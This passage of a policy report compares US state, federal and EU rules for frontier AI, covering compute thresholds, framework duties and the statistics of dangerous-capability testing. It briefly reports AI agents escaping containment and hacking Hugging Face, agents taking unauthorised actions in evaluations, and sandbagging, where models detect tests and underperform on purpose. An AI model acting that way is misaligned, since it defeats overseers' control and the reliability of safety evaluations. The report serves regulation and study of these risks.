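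### Powerful models below the threshold

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user backslashN (2026) pointed to a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. If so, counting later training would not bring these models within the scope of the state laws.

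A Claude model below 10²⁶ is not a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois, even if it is more capable than a rival's model above the threshold. Anthropic therefore does not have to publish a transparency report when it releases one, though it can do so voluntarily. Anthropic is still a large frontier developer if it has trained or begun to train even one model above the threshold, because its revenue is far above $500 million. Kaplan's "most" is consistent with such a model existing. In that case, Anthropic would have to publish and follow a framework, but the framework would only need to cover its frontier models. A company that kept every model below 10²⁶ would have no duties under these laws, whatever its revenue.

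Kaplan's statement does not exempt any Claude model from the EU rules. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations has used nine times the EU threshold.

The July FRONTIER Act adds the computation used in the original training run to that used in any later modification the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", so a company can't restart the count by giving an updated model a new name. The definition is less clear about distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, because it doesn't mention the computation used to train the larger model.

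Training computation used to be a better guide to capability. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training computation, and more of it reliably produced stronger models, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also make models much more capable through distillation, synthetic data and training them to reason. For example, in Kaplan's data, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The evaluations behind the index used different configurations, so small differences in score may mean little.

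Thresholds can also become too broad as computation gets cheaper, because more developers can afford to exceed a fixed limit, including developers well behind the leaders. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from a separate forecast that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. A fixed threshold can cover too many ordinary models while missing some of the most capable ones.

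The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports the limited scope of California's law but argues that the law's value depends partly on whether the state keeps the definition of "frontier" current. Legislators removed a power for the attorney general to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology must send the Legislature recommended changes every year, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first deadline.

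The July FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which allow developers to build dangerous models with less computation and so could be a good reason to lower the threshold.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing coverage on the company. A law might apply to any developer that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computation. US regulators already supervise banks and insurers as whole companies, partly because risky financial products change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are developing frontier AI.

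Their main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, shortly before the veto of SB 1047. OpenAI trained o1 to reason before answering, and it performed better when it had more time to think. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A spending threshold would have covered OpenAI regardless of how it improved its models.

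A company-level law can also cover risks that don't arise from any one model, such as an employee sabotaging internal safety systems or a company failing to protect a valuable training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't specify what duties the law should impose, and their proposal would work with either procedural or substantive ones. They accept that some requirements may still concern particular models.

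One objection is that a company's size is also only a proxy for danger. If algorithms keep improving, a small company may be able to build a dangerous model cheaply. California's legislature acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 (as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory) that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. But a threshold low enough to include those companies would burden many harmless ones.

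Spending can be as hard to measure as computation. A large technology company spends on AI for advertising, search and office software as well as on frontier models, and it could divide the work among subsidiaries. The July FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by combining affiliates' spending and counting it regardless of how the company records it in its accounts. But the Act also counts spending on security and evaluation, so a company close to the threshold could cross it by testing its models more thoroughly.

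A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, uses several measures of company size. Its criteria include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million in annual AI research spending and more than 500 AI staff. It has a separate test of what the company's systems can do.

The state laws and the July FRONTIER Act all consider a company's size, but none is an entity-based law in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sense, because size matters only once the company has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan's disclosure strengthens the case for removing that condition, at least for the richest developers. A legislature could cover those developers based on their spending and keep a model threshold for everyone else. Such a law would still miss a small company with an efficient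 and dangerous model, unless regulators could designate that model individually, as they can in the EU.

### The list of dangers

The American list is short and requires a very high level of harm. The July FRONTIER Act sets the same minimum as the state laws, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage in one incident, and the incident must also take one of these forms:

- The model gives help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
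- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill excludes information that people can easily find elsewhere and does not count a fall in share prices as property damage. The state laws are similar. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the think tank CSIS, found that every US frontier bill it examined covered weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human control, and that most also covered loss of control.

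The EU Code of Practice also covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and it is the only one of these instruments that lists harmful manipulation. The EU's concept of systemic risk includes violations of rights, disruption of infrastructure and environmental damage, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. If a model ran a campaign that deceived millions of voters without injuring anyone, the developer might have to address that danger under the EU rules but not under the American laws. Ten separate cyberattacks that each caused $200 million of damage, totaling $2 billion, would also fall outside the American definition.

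A short list of dangers gives developers a clearer idea of what to test and lets a small agency concentrate on the worst outcomes. Manipulation is harder to define, since advertising and political campaigns also try to change people's minds, and a government that regulates a model's power to persuade may end up regulating political speech. But a short list can exclude serious events. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that it was reportable in the EU.

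The revised FRONTIER Act adds recursive self-improvement to the dangers it covers, though this is a way of developing AI rather than an injury to people. California may go further, since a state report in November 2026 recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

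### Models used only inside the company

A developer may use a model for months before selling it, or never sell it. Meanwhile, the model might write the company's software, help train its successor or work with access to internal systems. Some dangers also appear during testing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people.

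A law that applies only at release would not cover models that developers use only internally. The July FRONTIER Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not trigger its deployment duties. However, its definition of catastrophic risk covers risks from a model's development, storage and use, and a large developer's framework must explain how it decides whether to use a model internally. California also covers internal use and requires large developers to submit summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state. In the EU, the Code's model report is due before a model goes on the market, which may be long after employees have begun to use it.

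The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft that members of Congress published in December 2026. It would go further by having government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before internal and external deployment, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Under the laws already in force, a model that is never released must exceed the computation threshold before the duties on internal use apply to it.

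## Writing the duty to test

A law that covers a model still has to define good testing. A legislature can use a standard from outside the company, such as the state of the art, the best testing practice available at the time. Or it can require each developer to write its own rules and follow them. The EU mainly uses an outside standard, while California, New York and Illinois rely on the developer's own frontier AI framework.

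### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets out its duty to test in a single clause, Article 55(1)(a). The clause requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The developer must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harmful things. The duty is procedural because the clause does not set a result that the model must achieve.

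Article 55's requirements that testing protocols be "standardised" and reflect the "state of the art" can conflict. Many organisations must agree on a protocol before it becomes standardised, which can take years, and a new way of testing can make it outdated within months. A developer that uses an established protocol may therefore fall behind the state of the art, while one that invents a better test shortly before release isn't using a standardised protocol. The article has no rule for resolving this conflict.

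The EU AI Act gives developers several ways to show that they have complied. They may rely on a code of practice until the EU has a harmonised standard, a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request. A developer that meets a harmonised standard is legally presumed to have fulfilled the duties that standard covers. A developer that uses neither must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means".

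In late July 2026, days before the AI Office could start enforcing the rules, METR still pointed developers to the Code of Practice for ways to comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to comply by other means.

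Signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) protects a company less than following a harmonised standard would. Under the Code's first objective, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so a signatory could follow the Code and still be found to have tested inadequately.

### What the Code requires of an evaluation

The Code doesn't prescribe a fixed set of tests. As the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, developers can choose from methods such as question sets, benchmarks, adversarial testing, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. They must also do some open-ended testing to look for abilities they did not expect. (The institute is a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk.)

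Appendix 3 of the Code sets quality standards for the tests in the full risk assessment that a developer must complete before placing a model on the market. The standards don't apply to the lighter tests that developers also run during development, for example each time training computation reaches a certain level.

The appendix first requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model can break into computer networks:

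- **Internal validity** means that the result is accurate within the test itself. The test lacks it if the model saw the answers during training, if a software bug stopped the model from finishing, or if there were too few tasks.
- **External validity** means that the result is a reasonable guide to what the model would do elsewhere. A test on a simulated network with no defenders may reveal little about an attack on a bank. The Code suggests documenting how the test environment differs from the real world.
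- **Reproducibility** means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A developer can demonstrate this by giving the AI Office its materials or having an independent team repeat the test.

The developer must also use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, to reduce the risk that evaluators fail to bring out an ability or that the model hides it. Hiding an ability is often called sandbagging, and the Code's definition of deception includes cases where a model detects an evaluation and deliberately performs badly.

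Two minimum requirements make the elicitation standard more concrete. Evaluators must be at least as good at eliciting the model's capabilities as the people who might misuse it, and they must test it in conditions like those in which customers will use it. If a criminal group could connect the model to hacking tools and let it work for a week, testing it on single questions isn't enough. These minimums depend on what attackers and customers can do, so developers can't lower them by agreeing among themselves to test less.

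Developers must also test any safeguards that their case for releasing the model depends on. For example, a developer that relies on a filter to block requests for malware has to find out whether users can get around it. The Code's definition of a "model" generally includes versions with few or no safeguards, so testing only the version that customers will see would not normally be enough.

The remaining requirements concern people and resources. An evaluation team needs technical skill and knowledge of the danger being tested. The Code's examples of suitable qualifications include a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a published and widely used evaluation method, or three years of work in the field. It gives 20 business days as an appropriate length for most evaluations. The team also needs deep access to the model, enough computing power to repeat long tests, and engineers to find bugs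 and refusals that artificially lower the score. In most cases, independent outside evaluators must also test the model.

The AI Office can check most of these resource requirements from records. It can confirm fairly easily whether a team had 20 days, but it needs much more expertise to judge whether a simulated network was realistic. A well-funded team can still design a poor test, so the office can't treat adequate resources as proof of rigour.

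### Who decides what the state of the art is

The Code defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of such models accept as the best. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. If the industry settled on weak tests, the state of the art would therefore stay the same. But much of the most advanced AI research happens inside the companies that the Code covers, and the definition doesn't specify whether the others must match a method that one company keeps secret.

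The developer makes the initial choice of testing methods and must be able to justify it if the AI Office asks. It can use a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out the risk. For example, a simple test might show that a small model can't complete even the first steps of a cyberattack. The Code also encourages recognizing new methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

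The AI Office can then disagree. It can also influence the standard in advance, because signatories have agreed to interpret the safety chapter in line with its guidance. It chairs a Signatory Taskforce that is meant to make companies apply the Code consistently. Officials can use the Taskforce to compare practices regularly, but companies can also use it to influence what officials come to regard as normal.

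The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter thought the Commission needed to do more. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called for regular updates, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases and continuing guidance in between. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier and working out what they meant for the office. Without people in that role, officials could easily accept a testing method that was a year out of date.

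In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that developers' discretion under the Act and the industry's role in setting standards could weaken the limits on AI agents. A harmonised standard would give companies more certainty than the Code, but it would not necessarily solve this problem, because Hadfield and Clark's objection to industry-dominated committees could apply to it too. A detailed standard could also become outdated while still giving companies a presumption of compliance.

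Government institutes are developing technical guidance that could fill some of the gaps. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of such institutes, published a best-practice document in July 2026. It explains how to choose a test, design the protocol, experiment with elicitation, write the code, and run and debug the test. It covers only automated evaluations, in which software usually grades the model's answers, so it is little help with a laboratory trial involving human volunteers. A regulator could still use it as evidence of what competent evaluators do.

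The main US federal bodies for this work are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models. California requires developers to describe how they incorporate national standards but doesn't name any. Under that requirement, NIST or CAISI guidance binds a developer only to the extent that the developer promises in its framework to follow it.

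Under the text of Illinois SB 315, a state agency can designate a federal law or guidance document as an alternative way to comply. To qualify, the law or document must have incident reporting requirements at least as strict as the state's and require equivalent independent audits. Guidance on how to run a benchmark would not meet those conditions by itself.

### What the state laws require a framework to describe

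California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of SB 53 that deals with frameworks, requires a large developer to describe its approach to ten subjects:

- incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices
- setting and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- applying safeguards based on those assessments
- reviewing assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company
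- using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures
- protecting unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure through internal governance that staff carry out these processes
- managing risks from internal use, including a model that circumvents oversight

The word "test" never appears in the California section. The section requires developers to describe how they assess capabilities, which is different from requiring them to run an evaluation of a certain quality. One company could promise in its framework to run a month of hacking tests with professional tools, while another could promise that senior staff will review published research and discuss whether the model seems dangerous. Both would have described how they assess capabilities. The second would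 probably breach Article 55 in Europe, because it wouldn't have evaluated its model, but nothing in the California section clearly prohibits its approach.

METR reads the state requirements more strictly. Discussing Illinois's law, which uses the same wording, it argues that developers must carry out risk assessments because their transparency reports have to summarise the assessments and their results. This is a reasonable reading, since a developer can't summarise an assessment it hasn't done. But the reports only have to cover assessments conducted "pursuant to" the developer's own framework, so the duty to assess is only as demanding as that framework.

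Because a company must comply with its framework, even its detailed promises about testing are binding. Suppose a company's framework promises to give a model five attempts at every hacking task, but staff give the model only one because the launch is near. The company has broken the law even if the model is harmless. If it then publishes a transparency report implying that it followed its framework, it may also have broken the ban on materially false or misleading statements. That ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

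The analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to ensure safety. The section encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practices in their disclosures, but doesn't require them to.

New York's RAISE Act requires more detailed frameworks than SB 53, according to METR. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the act also gives rulemaking authority to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. A regulator with this authority may be able to clarify a vague requirement without waiting for the legislature to amend the law.

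Illinois will require frameworks on the same ten subjects as California. It will also require a yearly outside audit, which will make it riskier for a company to ignore its testing promises but won't strengthen weak ones. The engrossed bill, which preceded the final Act, also requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format to help outsiders verify developers' claims.

Illinois requires transparency reports from 2027, and these must summarise assessments made under the developer's framework, but the state does not require a framework until 2028. Developers will probably use the frameworks they already need in California and New York.

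### Vague promises and later changes

A binding framework gives a company a reason to promise less. When frameworks were voluntary, a company that broke an ambitious promise risked only embarrassment. Now that fines are possible, its lawyers have good reason to remove numbers and deadlines. A company can easily break a promise to run 200 tasks with five attempts each, and a prosecutor can easily prove that it did, but a promise to conduct "appropriate evaluations" is almost impossible to break.

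A company could also keep two documents, a cautious framework to meet the legal requirement and a more ambitious voluntary policy for the public. The duty to comply applies only to the framework. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still cover the voluntary policy, but a company that made a promise honestly and later changed its mind would not have made a false statement.

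Developers can also rewrite their frameworks. California requires them to review the framework at least once a year. Like New York and Illinois, it also gives them 30 days to publish and justify any material change. The California statute doesn't set a standard for the justification or require an official to approve the change. It also leaves unclear whether a company could adopt a weaker testing rule, release a model under it the next day and publish the change several weeks later. The state could argue that the company remained bound by the published version until it replaced it.

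Anthropic made a significant change of this kind in February 2026, when it removed its commitments to pause, meaning to hold back its models if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. The commitments covered what would happen after a test, but SB 53 applies the same rules to changing them as to changing the test itself. Anthropic did not need California's permission for the change. It had to publish the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days if the commitments were part of its SB 53 framework, but not if they appeared only in a separate voluntary policy.

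Companies need some freedom to revise their frameworks. A testing promise can become useless as models change, and a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful competitors. Companies would also be more cautious about making promises if the law prohibited them from ever weakening one. But this freedom makes a promise least reliable when keeping it becomes expensive, which is when the public most needs it.

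The EU Code limits such changes. A signatory must keep its framework at least at the state of the art and record how and why it changed each version. It must give the AI Office the unredacted update within five business days of confirming it. After placing a model on the market, it must also assess at least once a year whether the framework is adequate and record any failures to follow it. By signing the Code, Anthropic separately committed to proceed with a model only if the systemic risks are acceptable, and that commitment remains even if Anthropic removes a promise from its own policy.

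The public sees less under the Code, however. Signatories have to publish only a summary of their framework, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. California requires developers to publish the framework itself, although they can redact trade secrets and sensitive security information.

### Whether publication improves testing

Supporters of the American approach argue that publication can limit the damage from letting developers write their own rules. If every large developer publishes its framework, researchers, customers and journalists can identify the weakest, and other companies can copy the best. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats SB 53 as an example of the approach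 Bommasani and colleagues recommended, and lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make.

Outsiders could compare companies' frameworks before SB 53 took effect. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The versions it examined all dated from April to September 2025, and four of the five had version numbers above 1.0. Companies were already revising these documents regularly, so anyone checking whether standards are rising has to compare successive versions as well as companies.

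The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what developers reported about their elicitation. One of the practices it records is publishing "pass@5" results, which count a task as solved if the model succeeds in any of five attempts. This can change a score dramatically. If a model has an independent 20% chance of success on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in five is

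1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.67, or 67%.

A company that reports 20% and another that reports 67% could therefore have equally capable models. Readers can tell only if both companies disclose how many attempts they allowed. California requires companies to summarize each assessment and its results, but doesn't require them to use a common format or describe how they elicited the model's capabilities.

The institute used Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code, which covers elicitation, as the benchmark for its comparison. This suggests that publication is more useful with an outside standard. Without one, readers who see that two companies test differently have less basis for deciding which is right.

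Publishing the frameworks could also lower standards. A company that tests more thoroughly than its competitors may learn from their frameworks that it could lawfully do less. Whether frameworks improve will depend on whether large customers, employees, legislators or others with influence over the companies object to the weaker ones.

### One testing clause drafted three ways

Suppose a legislature passes a law in 2027 to make developers test whether their models can carry out cyberattacks. At that time, most evaluators give a single AI agent an hour to complete each task. By 2029, attackers can run teams of agents for several days. How this change affects the duty to test depends on how the legislature worded the clause.

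It could specify the test:

> Before deploying a frontier model, a developer shall run the 200 hacking tasks in Schedule 1, allowing one agent ten attempts at each task and one hour per attempt, and shall report the score.

In 2027 this clause works well. Developers know what the test will cost, inspectors can check that they ran it, and the public can compare the scores. By 2029, developers still have to follow the one-hour limit, so the official score doesn't measure what a team of agents could do in three days. The tasks may also have appeared in training data, or every new model may solve nearly all of them, so a developer can comply fully and learn almost nothing. The legislature could let an agency revise the schedule each year, but the agency would need to keep up with new methods and write new tasks before the old ones became useless.

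It could instead refer to the state of the art:

> Before deploying a frontier model, a developer shall use state-of-the-art methods to evaluate the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, with elicitation at least equal to that available to likely attackers.

By 2029, without any amendment, the same words require tests with teams of agents and longer time limits, because attackers now work that way. The rule is harder to apply in 2028, when some developers have adopted the new method and others are unsure whether they must. The regulator has to decide when an expensive new technique became compulsory, and a company may challenge that decision.

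The clause can also fail if testing methods don't keep up with the models. Suppose models learn to recognise evaluations and hide their abilities, and nobody can reliably prevent it. A developer that uses the best available test would still comply, even though the test can't detect the danger. The EU Code partly addresses this by requiring developers to include a safety margin for under-elicitation when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

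Or the legislature could leave the method to the company:

> A developer shall publish a framework describing how it evaluates its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, shall comply with that framework, and shall publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

Under this clause, companies' testing commitments diverge over time. By 2029 one developer has promised to test teams of agents for a week, and another still runs its one-hour test from 2027. A third has replaced "ten attempts" with "an appropriate number of attempts" and explained that the old test cost too much. All three comply if they follow their current frameworks. The legislature can at least see the differences, and could base a stricter law on the first company's method.

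A drafter could combine the second and third clauses by requiring each developer to publish and follow a framework that meets the state of the art. The company with the old test would then have to update it, and the company that reduced its attempts would have to show that its new test was still good enough. The regulator would need experts who could judge whether the tests met the standard.

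## Running the tests and judging what they prove

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests a model for abilities that could cause serious harm. Evaluators describe the harm, choose tasks that stand in for it, bring out the model's best performance and find a baseline to compare that performance with. They then work out how uncertain the result is, compare it with a threshold and record what they did not test, though a developer can follow all these steps and still misjudge the danger.

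### Turning a feared harm into tasks

Evaluators start with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, how they would do it and which part of the work an AI model could make easier. "AI-enabled cyberattack" is too vague to test. A better threat model is that a criminal with little technical skill tells an AI model to break into a small company's network, and the AI model does so alone. Evaluators can build such a network, give the AI model hacking tools and leave it to work.

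Evaluators can choose from several proxies for the real act. A set of exam questions costs little and is reusable on every new model, but it tests only knowledge. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text, which usually tests one skill at a time. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must combine many skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds ranges because, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, real attacks involve dozens of steps across several machines and can take human experts weeks.

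"Construct validity" is how well a task measures what it is supposed to measure. A model might answer virology questions better than most virologists but be unable to help a beginner whose cells keep dying. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adapts a framework of four kinds of validity from the social sciences and adds a principle of transparency.

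### Eliciting the best performance and finding a baseline

To elicit the model's best performance, evaluators have to decide how much computation it can use and whether to turn off its safeguards. With the safeguards off, the test measures what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them.

The amount of computation a model uses during a test can change its score considerably. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its cyber ranges. The strongest model was still improving as it approached that limit, so its score was a minimum estimate of its ability.

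Evaluators also need a baseline. A score of 40% on a virology test would be worrying if experts scored 25%, but much less so if students with a search engine scored 60%. If the concern is that a model will help people do harm, the natural baseline is how well similar people do without it. Human uplift studies make this comparison, and they increasingly inform decisions about deployment and safety (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026).

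An earlier model is a cheaper baseline. If it fails a task and the new model succeeds, evaluators know that the task is not trivial and that ability has increased, but not how either model compares with a human attacker. NIST observes that many evaluations lack a relevant baseline and that some published results omit even basic measures of uncertainty.

### How much a run of failures proves

Suppose a model tries to break into a test network 60 times and fails every time. Its true success rate could still be above zero. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures in a row is

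(1 − p)⁶⁰.

When p is 5%, this is about 0.046, so a model with a 5% success rate would fail all 60 attempts in nearly one experiment out of 20. Statisticians usually look for the highest rate that the data can't rule out at 95% confidence, which here means solving

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, or p ≈ 4.9%.

A shortcut for any test with no successes is to divide three by the number of attempts. For 60 attempts, this gives 5%.

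Ruling out a lower rate takes many more attempts. To rule out a success rate of 1%, the evaluator needs

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1,

which means 299 attempts, all of them failures. If one attempt succeeds, the evaluator needs 473 attempts in total to rule out 1%.

These low rates matter because attackers can try again. If a model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts is

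1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. But repeated attempts help less when they all fail for the same reason. A model that doesn't know about a particular software flaw may fail to find it 20 times in a row. The attacker also has to recognise success. A hacker knows immediately when a break-in has worked, but someone with 20 laboratory procedures from a model might need months to find out which of them was right.

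Evaluators can learn a lot about a model's performance on one task from sixty attempts at it, but little about its performance on other tasks, because the attempts are not independent evidence of its wider ability. In its guidance on statistics, NIST distinguishes between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The wider accuracy is harder to estimate because the evaluator has to account for how the result might vary with a different selection of questions.

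In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, assessed Moonshot's model Kimi K3. The evaluators gave it 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, a software engine used by the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice in any of them, while the strongest comparison models averaged 20 out of 41, according to TechInformed. The comparison models' success shows that many of the tasks were possible. If the 41 tasks were a random sample of such flaws, Kimi K3's true success rate could still be as high as 7%. The result would be weak evidence of how the model handles flaws in other kinds of software. NIST describes the assessment as preliminary and limited to a small set of benchmarks.

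### Comparing the result with a threshold

An evaluator should set the threshold before seeing the results, because it is easy to explain away a bad score afterwards. If a model fails all 60 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be almost 5%, so a developer that wants to show a rate below 1% must run more attempts or treat the question as unresolved. Whether the law should stop a release in that situation is a separate question.

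The wording of a threshold can reward a poor test. Suppose a law allowed release whenever a trial found "no statistically significant increase" in novices' success. A developer could pass by recruiting only ten volunteers, because a trial that small would rarely find a significant difference even if the model helped a great deal. A better rule would require the developer to show that the largest increase compatible with the data was below a set limit. A small trial would usually fail, because its data would be compatible with a wide range of increases.

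The last step is to record what the evaluators did not test. For a hacking evaluation, the record might note that the network had no human defenders, that each attempt ended after one day, and that only one agent worked at a time. Someone who later wants to use the model with a team of agents will then know the result may not apply.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The research organisation Active Site ran the largest published trial of whether AI models help novices with hands-on biology (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters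 that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial is not known to cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each person was in.

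The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the group without. If the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least that large in their favour about 6% of the time.

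The trial was too small to settle the question because so few people in either group completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, had predicted 12% and 27%. At the low rate that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The success rate with AI could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times the rate without it.

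A law might ban any model that raises novices' success by more than 10 percentage points. The models would pass on the three core tasks, where the difference was probably between −10 and +7 points by Newcombe's method, a standard way to compare two proportions. But if the agency had chosen cell growing as its test, the observed increase of 13.5 points would exceed the limit. The result also depends on whether the law measures the increase in percentage points or as a ratio. A rule against doubling the success rate would leave the core result unresolved, since the data allow an increase of up to 2.6 times.

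Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

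A computer-based study had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet across eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks. The two results are compatible because a model can supply a correct written answer more easily than it can teach someone to handle cells. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

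Experts also have to decide what a given increase in novices' success would mean for the public. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold increase, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. Their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the completed trial's results and one another's forecasts. These estimates are still informed judgements that nobody can check against a record of past AI-assisted outbreaks.

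### Hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute

AISI's first cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from early exploration to complete control. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

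Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But they prove that the model can complete the attack, as even one success would have. Evaluators can show that a dangerous ability exists much more easily than that it doesn't.

Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer parts of the range and never reached the industrial part, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A report that gave only the failing score could have misled readers.

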